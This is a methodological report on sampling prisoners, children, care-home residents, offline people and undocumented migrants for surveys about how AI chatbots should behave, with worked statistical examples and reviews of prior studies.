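The US Bureau of Justice Statistics has interviewed random samples of state prisoners since 1974, though at long intervals. *Methodology: Survey of Prison Inmates, 2016* (Glaze, 2019) describes a recent round, which covered adults in state prisons and those serving federal sentences, but not people in local jails.

The researchers randomly selected prisons from a list of 2,001, giving larger ones a higher chance, and then chose roughly the same number of prisoners from each. A prison with 2,000 inmates was twice as likely to be selected as one with 1,000, but each of its inmates was then half as likely to be chosen, so prisoners in large and small prisons had about the same overall chance. The researchers also selected extra women, who would otherwise have been too few to analyse separately.

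| Outcome | Number | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Prisons that took part | 364 of 370 | 98.4% |
| Prisoners interviewed | 24,848 of 35,509 | 70.0% |
| Prisoners who refused | 6,934 | 19.5% |
| Prisoners whom the prison did not allow to take part | 2,376 | 6.7% |
| Prisoners not interviewed for other reasons | 1,351 | 3.8% |

Interviewers met prisoners face to face, read the questions aloud in English or Spanish and typed the answers into a laptop. An interview took about 50 minutes. The questions were mainly factual and covered prisoners' offences, families, health, drug use and life in prison, but the same procedure would work for asking their opinions about AI.

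Most of the prisoners the authorities excluded were in one state, which barred interviewers from meeting anyone outside the general prison population. That ruled out people in restrictive housing, who are held apart from other inmates, for example as a punishment or for their own protection. These prisoners may well have stronger views than others on surveillance and on how prisons use technology, so a developer should ask for access to them before choosing which prisons to visit.

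The Bureau compared prisoners who answered with those who did not on traits in the prison records, such as age and length of sentence, and found only small differences. This is reassuring for a survey about prisoners' backgrounds, but two prisoners of the same age and sentence can differ in how much they trust an interviewer, and prison records don't show that.

### The Marshall Project's political surveys

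The Marshall Project has shown that an organisation without the government's powers can also collect opinions in prison. For its first survey, it printed questions on a tear-out page in *News Inside*, its magazine for prisoners, enclosed a stamped envelope, and mailed 30,000 copies. Edovo, a company that supplied tablets to 142 prisons and jails, offered a digital version. The team had hoped for 1,000 responses but received more than 8,000, about 7,600 of them by tablet. Some prisoners photocopied the form for others, and one wrote out all the questions by hand.

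*What Do We Really Know About the Politics of People Behind Bars?* (2020) reports that 45% of white respondents backed Donald Trump and about 30% chose a Democrat, one of many results that contradicted the common belief that prisoners favour the Democrats. Party labels were also a poor guide to opinions on particular issues. Three quarters of Republicans in prison supported a higher minimum wage, compared with 43% of Republican voters outside. The Marshall Project thinks this is probably because prisoners tend to be poor. A developer that used Republicans outside prison to estimate what Republicans inside want could be badly wrong.

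The Marshall Project's *'Trump Remains Very Popular Here'* (2024) describes a second, much larger survey of more than 54,000 people in 785 prisons and jails. Two tablet companies distributed the questions, and participants earned small credits for games and media. About half of respondents said they would vote for Trump. A third thought he should go to prison for his crimes, compared with about half of people outside.

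Recruiting by tablet is fast and cheap, but the sample depends on which prisons the tablet companies serve. Nearly 18% of respondents in 2024 were in California, although the state holds about 8% of US prisoners. In 2020, Republican-leaning states were over-represented. The 2024 respondents were also whiter than the prison population, and 12% were women, compared with 7% of people in state and federal prisons.

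White people were overrepresented among respondents, but this had little effect on the main result. Among respondents who gave their race, 37% identified as white alone, while the white share in state and federal prisons is 31%. Of the white respondents, 61% supported Trump. If his overall support was 50%, about 44% of the other respondents must have supported him. Reducing the white share to 31% would therefore lower his overall support by only about 1 point.

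Interest in politics may matter more, and weighting by race can't correct for it. The Marshall Project warns that people who chose to answer may already follow politics. *Survey of the Incarcerated* (2024), from Incite at Columbia University, presents results from more than 40,000 of the respondents and offers some support for this. About 42% discussed politics at least a few times a week, and two thirds felt they had the skills and knowledge to take part in it. Still, 14% never discussed politics, so the survey also attracted people with little interest in it, perhaps because of the game credits.

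An open invitation like this has no meaningful response rate, because nobody knows how many people saw it. In a guide for journalists, The Marshall Project (2024) therefore recommends writing that half "of respondents" in a state prefer a candidate, rather than half of the state's prisoners. A developer that surveyed prisoners by tablet should word its results the same way.

A random sample of prisons avoids most of these problems but raises another. Prisoners in the same facility influence each other. For example, The Marshall Project reports that racial segregation inside prisons determines which news programmes people watch and whom they mostly spend time with. Interviewing 64 people in one prison therefore yields less information than interviewing 64 people in 64 prisons. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

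effective number of interviews = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of interviews, m is the number per prison, and r measures how alike the answers within a prison are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different prisons) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.05 and a developer interviews 64 people in each of 16 prisons, the 1,024 interviews give about as much information as 247 independent ones. Interviewing 20 people in each of 50 prisons gives about as much information as 513 independent interviews, from a total of 1,000. Visiting more prisons costs more, because the team has to negotiate access and travel to each one.

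A separate prison sample is necessary. A national survey of 1,000 American adults would include fewer than ten prisoners if they were sampled in proportion to their numbers. That is too few to report their views separately, or for software such as Polis to identify them as an opinion group.

### Obstacles inside prison

Prisoners may worry that refusing will annoy staff or harm their chances of early release. Before each government interview, the Bureau's interviewers told prisoners, orally and in writing, that taking part was voluntary. Almost a fifth of eligible prisoners refused, most of them after talking to an interviewer, which suggests that many felt free to say no.

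The Bureau also asked prisoners for permission to link their answers to government records on matters such as employment and criminal history. More than 99% of participants agreed to everything it asked for, but this result is harder to interpret, because the interviewers combined the request with the invitation to the survey and offered a narrower option only to people who refused or raised concerns. Prisoners who are used to following instructions may have accepted the default. A developer that wants to train a model on prisoners' answers should ask for that permission separately.

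**Monitored communication.** Prison staff can often read letters and listen to phone calls, and tablet surveys run on a prison-approved system. Face-to-face interviews with outsiders avoid these channels, but they are private only if no guard can overhear. Tablets may be good enough for asking how a chatbot should discuss politics, but an interviewer would be safer for asking whether AI should monitor prisoners' phone calls.

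**Fear of reprisal.** The government survey promised to keep answers confidential. The Marshall Project shared some respondents' comments without names, and its reporters wrote only to people who had said they welcomed contact. AI researchers would need to be especially careful with written answers because they often publish whole datasets. A comment about a particular job or incident could identify its writer to prison staff even without a name, so researchers should remove such details or publish only totals.

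**Literacy.** In 2008, 56% of US inmates had not completed high school, according to Pettit, but most respondents to the 2020 Marshall Project survey had. The figures are from different years, but they suggest that a survey people have to read themselves misses many of those with the least education. The government's interviewers solved this by reading every question aloud. A tablet could do the same with recorded speech, which would also help people who read well but not in English.

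The Marshall Project notes that prisoners who work usually earn far less than the minimum wage. The £9 an hour that PRISM paid participants might exceed a day's wages in prison, which would make it hard for prisoners to turn down a study they disliked. But paying nothing treats their time as worthless and tends to attract only people who care about the topic. The Marshall Project compromised by covering postage in 2020 and offering small tablet credits in 2024.

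Some prisoners surveyed in 2024 said they could not answer questions about election candidates because they had too little access to news. One could read only headlines because the full articles required a subscription. Prisoners who have never been able to use a chatbot know even less about them, and some have been in prison since before ChatGPT existed. Interviewers can show them two chatbot replies and ask which is better, as with offline people.

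In the United States, a federal regulation (45 CFR 46, Subpart C) sets extra conditions for research with prisoners that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or funds. The ethics board that reviews a study must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners' interests. Rewards must not be so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that they make it hard for prisoners to weigh the risks. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners so in advance.

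Subpart C also limits what researchers may study. It allows low-risk research on prisoners as a group and on conditions that particularly affect them. A survey about risk scores or surveillance in prison would probably qualify more easily than one about a chatbot's sense of humour. A company that pays for its own survey may fall outside these rules, but it could still follow them, for example by asking prisoners to help write the questions, as The Marshall Project did in 2020.

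### Prisoners who label data for AI

Some prisoners already contribute to AI without having a say in how it behaves. In Finland, prisoners have done paid work for technology companies, labelling text used to train AI systems. A labeller might mark whether an article that mentions Apple is about the company or the fruit. The technology company has already decided what counts as a correct answer, so prisoners aren't asked for their own opinions.

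This work shows that prison authorities will sometimes let prisoners use computers for AI tasks. Researchers could ask to use the same equipment for a survey about values, but they should keep the survey separate from the paid work so that nobody fears losing their job for refusing to take part.

### Care homes, psychiatric hospitals and barracks

Many household surveys also leave out people in care homes, psychiatric hospitals and barracks. As in prisons, managers know who lives there and control access to them, but each setting has a different main difficulty.

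In care homes, the difficulty is often whether residents can understand the questions and give consent, since many have dementia. The prison survey classified 339 people, less than 1% of the prisoners selected, as ineligible because their mental condition prevented them from completing an interview. Excluding so few hardly mattered, but the same rule could remove a large share of care home residents while the response rate among the rest still looked excellent. Researchers should therefore report how many people they excluded for this reason. They can reduce the number by asking short, concrete questions when residents are most alert.

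Psychiatric hospitals can resemble prisons because some patients cannot leave. Sawyer and colleagues count people in state psychiatric hospitals among those in confinement. Patients may fear that an odd answer will delay their discharge, so an interviewer needs to be independent of the staff who treat them. A patient who is too ill to answer may recover within weeks, so a second visit is worthwhile.

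Soldiers in barracks can usually go online, so they can join web panels even where household surveys leave them out. The main risk is pressure from superiors, because an invitation sent through a commanding officer can feel like an order. An outside organisation can avoid this by inviting soldiers directly and never telling their officers who answered.

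## Can children be asked, and from what age?

Children can answer carefully written questionnaires from about age seven, and ones similar to those for adults from about 11 or 12. They are easy to find because schools keep lists of their pupils. They are missing from AI value elicitation mostly because organisers set a minimum age, such as 16 or 18.

Leaving children out of a survey causes no error if the developer claims to describe only adults. But many chatbot users are children, so an adult survey covers too narrow a population for a developer that wants rules for all its users. In a country where a quarter of people are under 18, a 20-point difference between children's and adults' answers would make an adult survey's result differ from the whole population's by 5 points.

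### Children's use of AI

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) draws on household surveys in ten countries, including Brazil, Jordan and Pakistan. In each country, interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 and about 1,000 of their parents or caregivers. On average, 38% of the children had used AI, compared with 12% of the parents. An adults-only survey in these countries would therefore leave out the family members most likely to use AI.

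Those surveys ended in early 2025, and use has probably grown since. UNICEF cites newer research in which about seven in ten European children and 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used generative AI. The European research also shows that large surveys of children about AI are feasible, since it included more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026).

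Younger children use AI less. The Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025) reports that 22% of 780 British children aged 8 to 12 had used it.

Some children consult AI on personal matters, where a chatbot's rules are especially important. In UNICEF's ten countries, 11% of the children who used AI had asked it for advice about something that worried them. Among the young British users, 39% of those with additional learning needs had sought personal advice, compared with 16% of the others. Judging from the published percentages, the 39% figure is based on only about 35 children, so its margin of error is about 16 points.

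### How children answer at different ages

*Children as Respondents in Survey Research* (Borgers, de Leeuw and Hox, 2000) reviewed research on questioning children, and *Improving Data Quality when Surveying Children and Adolescents* (de Leeuw, 2011) turned it into practical rules. The table summarises the advice.

| Age | Understanding and memory | Social influence | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
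| 7 to 10 | Take words literally; struggle with "not" and "or"; remember less than adults | Want to please adults and fear a wrong answer | Short questions about the here and now, with two or three possible answers |
| 10 to 12 | Still literal; memory close to an adult's from about 11 | Start to compare themselves with others | Four or five possible answers, ideally on a card |
| 12 to 16 | Understand logic and negation, but need more time than adults | Very sensitive to what friends think | Simple versions of adult questionnaires, filled in privately |
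| 16 and over | Similar to adults | Still sensitive to friends | Adult questionnaires with five to seven possible answers |

The two works disagree about children under seven. Borgers and colleagues think researchers can interview children from age four if they take extreme care and present the questions as a game, while de Leeuw rules out questionnaires for this group. The age limits come mostly from studies in Western Europe and the United States, and de Leeuw warns that children with little schooling may develop the skills needed to answer questions later. A developer running a global survey should therefore test its questions in each country instead of applying one minimum age everywhere.

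Children who take a question literally can give answers that look fine but are wrong. In one study, children said they had not been on a school field trip because they had been on a "class" field trip. In a British survey, some young people who were asked about "people my age" tried to guess the interviewer's age.

Older children also give more consistent answers. Borgers and colleagues reanalysed three large sets of classroom questionnaires using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a person's answers to several questions on the same subject fit together. A value of 1 would be a perfect fit. The average was 0.65 at age 9 to 10, 0.70 at 11 to 12 and 0.83 at 14 to 15.

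Alpha estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between children rather than noise. If real opinions vary equally at both ages, a survey needs 0.83 / 0.65 = 1.28 times as many nine-year-olds as 14-year-olds for an equally precise average. That is a modest increase, so inconsistency is a weak reason to exclude nine-year-olds.

Children's wish to please adults is a bigger problem, because a larger sample does not cancel it out. Suppose 20% of young children agree with whatever an adult reads to them, and 40% of the others support a certain rule. Measured support is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%, which wrongly suggests that most children support the rule. De Leeuw recommends telling children that the questions are not a school test, that no answer is wrong and that the researcher does not know the right answer.

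Reading questions aloud helps children who read poorly, but some will still not understand them. When an instructor read 25 yes/no questions to 443 Dutch children aged seven to eight, those with low reading test scores skipped about twice as many as the others. Computers can reduce the number of blank answers. In another Dutch study, primary school pupils left 14.1% of answers blank on paper but only 5.7% on a computer, where it is harder to skip a page by mistake.

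A low rate of skipped questions doesn't guarantee good answers, however. The survey researcher Marek Fuchs notes that younger children skip fewer questions than older ones when the answer options are ambiguous, and thinks this probably reflects their stage of development. Younger children may not notice the ambiguity.

### A statement rewritten for a nine-year-old

Adults in Collective Constitutional AI voted on short, abstract statements. A statement in that style might be, "An AI should never pretend to be human or give personal advice without admitting that it may be wrong."

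De Leeuw gives a formula for estimating the age at which a child can read a text:

reading age = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 10.59

The statement has 19 words and 29 syllables, so its reading age is 0.39 × 19 + 11.8 × 1.53 − 10.59, or about 15. A typical 15-year-old would answer only half of the questions about such a text correctly. De Leeuw therefore recommends a reading age two years below the children's actual age, or seven for nine-year-olds.

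The statement also contains two separate rules, so a child who likes one and dislikes the other can't answer. The first step is to split them. A question about the second rule could read:

"You ask a chatbot how old a turtle can get. The chatbot has to guess. Answer A gives you a number. Answer B gives you the same number and tells you it's a guess. Which answer do you like better?"

This version has a reading age of just under seven and no longer uses the words "never", "or" and "without". The interviewer would first explain what a chatbot is, then show the two answers on cards, with a third card for "I don't know". Because the child chooses between two answers, they can't say yes just to please the interviewer. Half of the children should see the cards in the opposite order, in case some always pick the first one.

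The formula measures only length, so researchers still need to test the question on a few children and ask them to explain it in their own words. Some might think it is a quiz about turtles. Others might prefer Answer A because it is shorter, which has nothing to do with honesty.

The new question also measures something slightly different, because the adults judged a general rule, while the child judges one case in which a wrong answer does no harm. A developer would need several cases, including one about a health worry, before inferring a rule. To compare children with adults, it should show adults the same cards.

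### What children have said about AI

Several organisations have already asked children about AI, though mostly about its place in their lives and less about how a chatbot should reply.

| Exercise | Children | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF survey | About 10,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in ten countries | Household interviews |
| UNICEF consultations | Children aged 10 to 17 in seven countries | Discussions about their best interests online |
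| Alan Turing Institute survey | 780 aged 8 to 12 in the UK | Online questionnaire, with their parents also taking part |
| Alan Turing Institute workshops | 40 aged 9 to 11 in two Scottish schools | Three days of creative activities and discussion |
| Children's Parliament project | 140 aged 8 to 12 in Scotland | Workshops between 2022 and 2025, plus a survey of 1,269 children |

In UNICEF's survey, 34% of children worried about people using AI for scams, 32% about false information and 26% about fake sexual images. Only 15% worried that AI would give them bad advice, although a chatbot's rules can do more about this risk than about the others. Another 23% gave no opinion, mainly children who had never used AI. The pattern is similar among offline adults. Developers should record these answers as missing opinions, not as opposition.

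The consultations were more open. Özkul and Vosloo (2025), in *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, report that AI came up in all seven countries even though it was not the focus. Some children valued it for explaining difficult subjects, and others feared that it would weaken their ability to think. Some misunderstood it; one child in Sierra Leone believed that ChatGPT "won't tell anyone at all" about confidential information. Özkul and Vosloo do not count how many children held each view, so the consultations can't replace a survey, though they can suggest questions for one.

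In the Alan Turing Institute's workshops, children were particularly concerned about AI's effect on the environment. They wanted AI to benefit society and to support children with additional learning needs. Many were learning about generative AI for the first time, so the workshop material may have influenced which concerns they raised.

Many children liked generative AI less after trying it. Children of colour, for example, were often frustrated or upset that it did not produce pictures that looked like them. But in the Institute's surveys, people with more experience of AI were usually more positive about it. These results could both hold if people who dislike AI stop using it, leaving mostly satisfied people among experienced users. They are a reason to doubt that people generally come to like AI more as they use it, which is one of the explanations Anthropic offered for the gap between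 adult users and non-users.

Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026) describes the longest project, in which the Scottish charity worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish AI Alliance. Most of the work involved 116 children in four school classes, who first learned about AI and their rights. They then met organisations that used AI, including a health research team, and made art about what they thought. A smaller group, called Investigators, turned the classes' views into 12 demands, including that companies should ask children before using their data to train AI and that AI should support teachers, not replace them.

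### Effects on policy and AI systems

The Scottish project seems to have changed policy. Children's Parliament took the demands to a group writing a framework for teaching about AI. Judy Robertson, a University of Edinburgh professor who worked on the framework, says the charity's work strongly influenced the draft. She gives most of the credit for putting children's rights at its centre to a member of the charity's staff who campaigned to make them prominent. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education* (2026), which assesses how separate guidelines for schools affect children's rights, says the views of those the government consulted, including organisations representing children, helped to shape the guidelines. The guidelines now state that schools should hear children's views when deciding how to use AI.

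A Glasgow team developing software to detect epileptic spasms in infants from video said the children's concerns had strengthened its plan to keep a human involved in the software's decisions.

The effect of UNICEF's work with children is harder to trace. The third version of its *Guidance on AI and children*, published in 2025, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy and the inclusion of children. The guidance drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries, but also on input from experts, governments and charities, and UNICEF does not say which requirements, if any, children changed.

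None of these projects reports that a developer changed a chatbot's rules or training because of what children said, and most were not designed to bring about such changes. The statement "AI should support, not replace, teachers" is useful to a school, but a developer can't tell from it how a chatbot should answer a pupil who wants a finished essay.

### Permission from parents and children

Researchers usually need both the child and a parent to agree. Róbert and Szczuka (2025), in *Satisfaction of adolescents aged 12–14*, note that most countries require a parent's permission for interviews with anyone under 18. Professional codes set lower ages. ESOMAR, an international association for market and opinion research, requires a parent's permission for children under 14, according to de Leeuw. Britain's Market Research Society requires it for those under 16, according to *Guidelines for conducting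 surveys with children*, an advice page from the survey company Conjointly.

Researchers need a parent's consent and also the child's own agreement, which they call assent. De Leeuw points out that assent requires an explanation the child can understand. A child who wants to please adults may find it hard to say no, so the interviewer should offer an easy way to stop, such as a red card to hold up.

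Requiring parental consent can also bias the sample. UNICEF found that children whose parents restrict what they do online are less likely to have used AI. Suppose 40% of children have such parents, and 30% of these parents give permission, compared with 60% of the others. Children with restrictive parents would then make up only 25% of the sample. Researchers could estimate this skew by putting one or two questions about household rules to parents who refuse permission.

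In the EU and the United States, data protection law requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from younger children. A child can leave an interview at any time, but if a developer trains a model on the answers, removing one child's answers from the finished model is much harder. The consent form should therefore ask about training separately, as the Scottish children demanded, and give families a deadline for withdrawing. A developer could also use only group totals to write its rules, and delete the individual answers.

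### Schools, parents and classmates

Sampling through schools is cheap, but it misses children who are not there. Children's Parliament acknowledges that it worked only in mainstream schools, so it did not reach children in special or residential schools, those educated at home or those who rarely attend. These children may have unusual needs. For example, a child too ill to go to school may rely on a chatbot for company or help with lessons.

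The type of school sampled also affects the results. In the Alan Turing Institute's survey, 52% of children at private schools had used generative AI, compared with 18% at state schools. A sample from state schools alone would have put overall use at 18% instead of 22%.

Classmates also resemble each other, as prisoners in the same facility do. If answers within a class are as alike as in the earlier prison example (r = 0.05), 116 children in four equal classes provide about as much information as 48 independent interviews. The Scottish project probably provided less than that, since its classes discussed AI together for two years. Using four classes was fine for generating ideas, but a developer that wants percentages should question a few children in each of many schools.

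According to Borgers and colleagues, the presence of parents, siblings or classmates can dramatically change children's answers. Even the distance between computers affected how openly American high school students answered questions about drugs. A teenager might similarly hide from a parent that they ask a chatbot about their worries, or exaggerate their distrust of AI to impress friends.

Children's privacy can conflict with their safety. The Market Research Society wants a responsible adult to stay on the premises during research at home or online. In the 1990s, a British household survey protected both by having young people listen to recorded questions on a Walkman and mark their answers in a booklet, so a parent in the room could not hear the questions. A phone with headphones would do the same today.

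### Should children's preferences decide?

AI companies are unsure how far to involve children. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* reports that participants in its discussions thought children's voices were important but questioned when and how to consult them safely. Some wondered whether caregivers or synthetic data could be used instead. For opinions and feelings, de Leeuw's rule is to ask the children themselves, which leaves open how well anyone else can predict their answers.

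The main legal reference is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and requires governments to give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. It does not give children the right to make the decisions alone. ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) points to UN guidance that applies the Convention to AI. The Convention also protects children's best interests, which the Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in schools* makes a primary consideration for any use of AI in class.

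What children want and what is good for them can differ, as new laws on chatbots illustrate. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen features of companion chatbots for users under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). From 1 January, these chatbots may not flatter a child, encourage secrecy or suggest that they are real people with emotions. The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) adds that chatbots must verify users' ages. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that a package of laws signed in California in September includes limits on chatbot sessions.

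Suppose a developer surveys 15-year-olds and 70% want a chatbot that acts like a friend with feelings. If their preferences decided directly, the developer would build it and break the law in New York. If only their interests counted, as adults judge them, the survey would have been unnecessary. If their views informed the adults' decision, the developer would refuse the request but ask why so many made it. It might learn that they are lonely, or merely that they find the current chatbot cold, a problem it could easily fix within the law.

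The best argument for giving children direct influence is that adults understand children's lives poorly. The Scottish children argued that AI systems made only by adults "won't understand children". UNICEF's figures partly support this, since most of the parents had never used AI. But some preferences rest on mistakes. A child who thinks that a chatbot keeps secrets may want it to encourage them to confide in it, and could change their mind after learning where the data goes. Adults have misconceptions too, but the law more often lets them bear the consequences of their own choices.

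Which approach is best probably depends on the question. Children can safely decide how a chatbot explains fractions or how playful it sounds, because they know what they like and a bad choice does little harm. On flattery, secrecy and sexual content, their interests should set limits that a survey cannot remove. Between these extremes, Article 12 suggests hearing children of all ages but giving more weight to a 16-year-old than to a nine-year-old. (Whether children should have a formal vote on a chatbot's rules is a question about legitimacy, which survey methods can't answer.)

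Consultation can easily become a formality. Children's Parliament hoped to create a lasting way for children to influence AI policy, but found that adults were reluctant to commit to one. A developer could make its consultation harder to ignore by publishing what children asked for and giving a reason for each request it rejects.

Even strict laws leave room for children's views. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US nonprofit, told the Associated Press that parts of the New York law are worded so broadly that the line between ordinary friendliness and banned behaviour is unclear. Developers will have to decide, for example, whether "Great question!" is flattery. They could show teenagers pairs of replies and ask which one is meant to keep them chatting longer. Children with additional learning needs should be well represented in such a test. Among young British users, 37% of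 them use AI for company, compared with 22% of the others, and they may be harmed most by a chatbot that is too cold or too clingy.

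## How can people who are on no list be reached?

Prisons and schools keep lists of the people in them, but nobody keeps a complete list of people who are offline, homeless or living in a country without permission. Researchers can find them through other kinds of samples, such as samples of addresses, phone numbers, friendships or the places where people eat and sleep. These methods usually cost more than a web panel, and some give much less precise results than a simple random sample of the same size would.

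### Panels with an offline option

Most offline people in rich countries have an address, so a survey company can find them by choosing homes or registered residents at random and sending an interviewer. The company can then give them a device with an internet connection, or let them answer by telephone or on paper.

*The Long-Term Impact of Different Offline Population Inclusion Strategies* (Cornesse and Schaurer, 2021) compared two German panels over their first two years. The German Internet Panel gave offline people a computer or tablet and an internet connection. The GESIS Panel mailed paper forms to people who did not use the internet and to internet users who did not want to take surveys online.

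| | German Internet Panel | GESIS Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Offline option | Device and connection | Paper forms |
| Members who used it | 7.8% | 37.8% |
| Members still answering after two years | About 60%, online or offline | 77% of online members, 62% of those on paper |
| Shortfall of people with little education, online members only | 45% | 58% |
| The same shortfall with all members | 42% | 29% |

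(A shortfall of 42% means that the panel had 58 such people for every 100 it should have had.)

People who accepted a device answered as reliably as everyone else, but few accepted. In the 2014 recruitment round, 18% of eligible offline people joined the German Internet Panel, compared with 50% of online people. Paper questionnaires brought in many more people, but only about a third of the GESIS members who used them were offline. The rest were reluctant internet users, who accounted for more than half of the improvement in how well the panel matched official statistics at the end of the two years. A developer should therefore offer paper to anyone who prefers it. The panels also differed in how they sampled and paid people, so paper may not explain all of the difference between them.

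In the United States, *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels* (Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen, 2023) recommends interviewing offline people by telephone rather than giving them devices. It cites a government survey in which 58% of offline households said they didn't need the internet or weren't interested in it, while 18% said it was too expensive. A free tablet does little for the first group, and the survey company has to teach people to use it and replace it when it breaks. Its three authors work for NORC, whose AmeriSpeak panel uses telephone interviews, but the German recruitment figures support their recommendation.

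An offline option helps only if the client pays for it. NORC says its AmeriSpeak panel covers about 97% of US households, but NORC's *AmeriSpeak Project Methods and Transparency Report* describes a personal finance survey that panel members could answer only online and in English.

Telephone and paper surveys also restrict what a developer can ask. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise ranked four candidate replies, which is hard to do after hearing them once over the phone. Phone respondents can probably compare two short replies at most. Paper surveys can include longer replies, but respondents can't try out a chatbot on paper.

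### Knocking on doors

In countries where most people are offline, the most dependable method is to visit them at home. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, does this by drawing small census areas at random, with more populous areas more likely to be chosen. Interviewers then pick households in each area by a fixed rule, such as walking a set route and stopping at regular intervals, and choose one adult in each household.

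Respondents do not need a phone or the ability to read for a face-to-face interview, and the interviewer can show them a chatbot on a tablet. But interviewers have to travel, speak the local language and come back when nobody is home, which makes this the most expensive of the common methods. Many people also refuse. The two German panels, which recruited face to face, got a first interview from only 39% to 52% of the people or households they approached.

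Household visits miss people who do not live in households and people in areas too dangerous to visit. Relatives may also listen in, which could matter if the interviewer asks whether a chatbot should keep a wife's questions secret from her husband.

### Telephone calls in low-income countries

Survey systems that include phone calls can deliver reliable data at a much lower unit cost than in-person surveys alone, according to *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* (Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, 2026), which draws on World Bank surveys in sub-Saharan Africa. People may also give similar answers by phone and in person. In *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned small business owners in Uganda to a phone or in-person interview and found that the method had little effect on average answers or dropout. However, these owners had taken part in an earlier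 survey, so they may have trusted the callers more than people contacted for the first time would.

The main weakness of reaching people by phone is that phone owners in low-income countries are more often men and more often live in towns. Even an entirely rural survey can have too many men. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) drew its sample in rural Pakistan from people two charities had helped and had phone numbers for, and 62% of respondents were men. A caller can ask to speak to a woman in the household, but this does not reach women in homes without a phone.

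Avdeenko and colleagues also tested whether recorded voices could replace human callers. They randomly assigned about 12,000 people to calls from an interviewer, recorded calls that people answered on their keypad, or a mixture. The approximate results were:

| Step | Human caller | Recorded voice |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up | 80% | 33% |
| Agreed to take part, of those who picked up | 96.5% | 7.5% |
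| Finished, of those who agreed | 96% | 9% |
| Finished, of everyone called | 74% | 0.2% |

The fixed costs of setting up and running the recorded calls were only about 16% of those for human callers, but so few people finished that each completed interview cost 88 times as much. People later said they had hung up because they were busy, distrusted automated calls or feared using up their phone credit. A woman's voice raised the consent rate somewhat. A developer could also refund the credit, but that wouldn't address people's lack of time or their distrust of automated calls.

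### Recruiting through friends and acquaintances

Undocumented migrants have good reason to avoid strangers who call or knock. Respondent-driven sampling avoids this problem by having members of a group recruit one another. A study of Venezuelan women in two Brazilian cities, *Using Respondent-Driven Sampling (RDS) to Identify the Healthcare Needs among Women*, shows the usual procedure. The researchers chose six well-connected women in one city and nine in the other as the first participants, known as seeds. Each seed received three coupons to give to other Venezuelan women she knew. The women who came forward with a coupon formed the first wave, and each received three coupons to recruit the next.

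If each participant recruits three others, six seeds lead to 18 women in the first wave, 54 in the second and 162 in the third, but many coupons go unused. In a Mexican study of people who inject drugs, participants recruited 1.5 others on average. At that rate, ten seeds would need about seven waves to produce 500 interviews.

The method reaches people whom other surveys miss. For *Barriers to sexual and reproductive health access among migrant women*, Bouaddi, Mendili and colleagues (2026) started with four seeds chosen by charities in Morocco and interviewed 1,213 women, 77% of whom were undocumented.

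People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers ask all participants how many members of the group they know and give each person a weight of one divided by that number:

estimated support = (sum of the supporters' weights) / (sum of everyone's weights)

Suppose 100 undocumented migrants answer whether a chatbot should give legal advice. Sixty of them know 20 other migrants each, and 45 of these 60 say yes. The other 40 know five each, and 10 of them say yes. Unweighted support is 55%. The weighted figure is:

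(45/20 + 10/5) / (60/20 + 40/5) = 4.25 / 11 = 39%

Weighting turns a majority into a minority here, because well-connected people are over-represented and think differently. But weighting depends on people counting their contacts correctly, and Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) found in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* that the reported numbers are imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. If the 60 well-connected migrants really knew 40 others each, true support would be 33%.

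An even bigger problem is that results vary widely from one sample to the next. In *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated the method on 85 real social networks for which they knew the right answers. One network consisted of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, mainly sex workers, people who injected drugs and their partners. The other 84 were friendship networks in American schools. The researchers drew 10,000 samples of 500 people from each network.

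The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but single estimates were often far off, because people tend to know others like themselves and a sample can stay within one part of the network. For a typical trait, 500 interviews were as precise as a simple random sample of about 85 people in the schools and 45 in Colorado Springs. That implies a margin of error of 11 to 15 points for a question that splits opinion evenly, instead of the usual 4. The standard method of calculating the margin understated it. Its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 62% of the time in the schools and 52% in Colorado Springs.

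Real studies probably do worse, since Goel and Salganik assumed that everyone recruits at random, always accepts a coupon and counts their contacts correctly. They also found that weighting usually made little difference, because the number of people someone knew was rarely related to the trait being estimated.

The Brazilian researchers planned for a sample half as precise as a simple random one and aimed for a margin of 4 points. If the networks they sampled resembled those in the simulations, the true margin was 7 to 9 points. In the Moroccan survey, 53% of the women came from Ivory Coast. This may be close to the true share, or it may reflect whom the four seeds happened to know. Health workers conducted the interviews in health centres, so women who avoid such places may have stayed away, which could partly explain why only 14% reported barriers to care.

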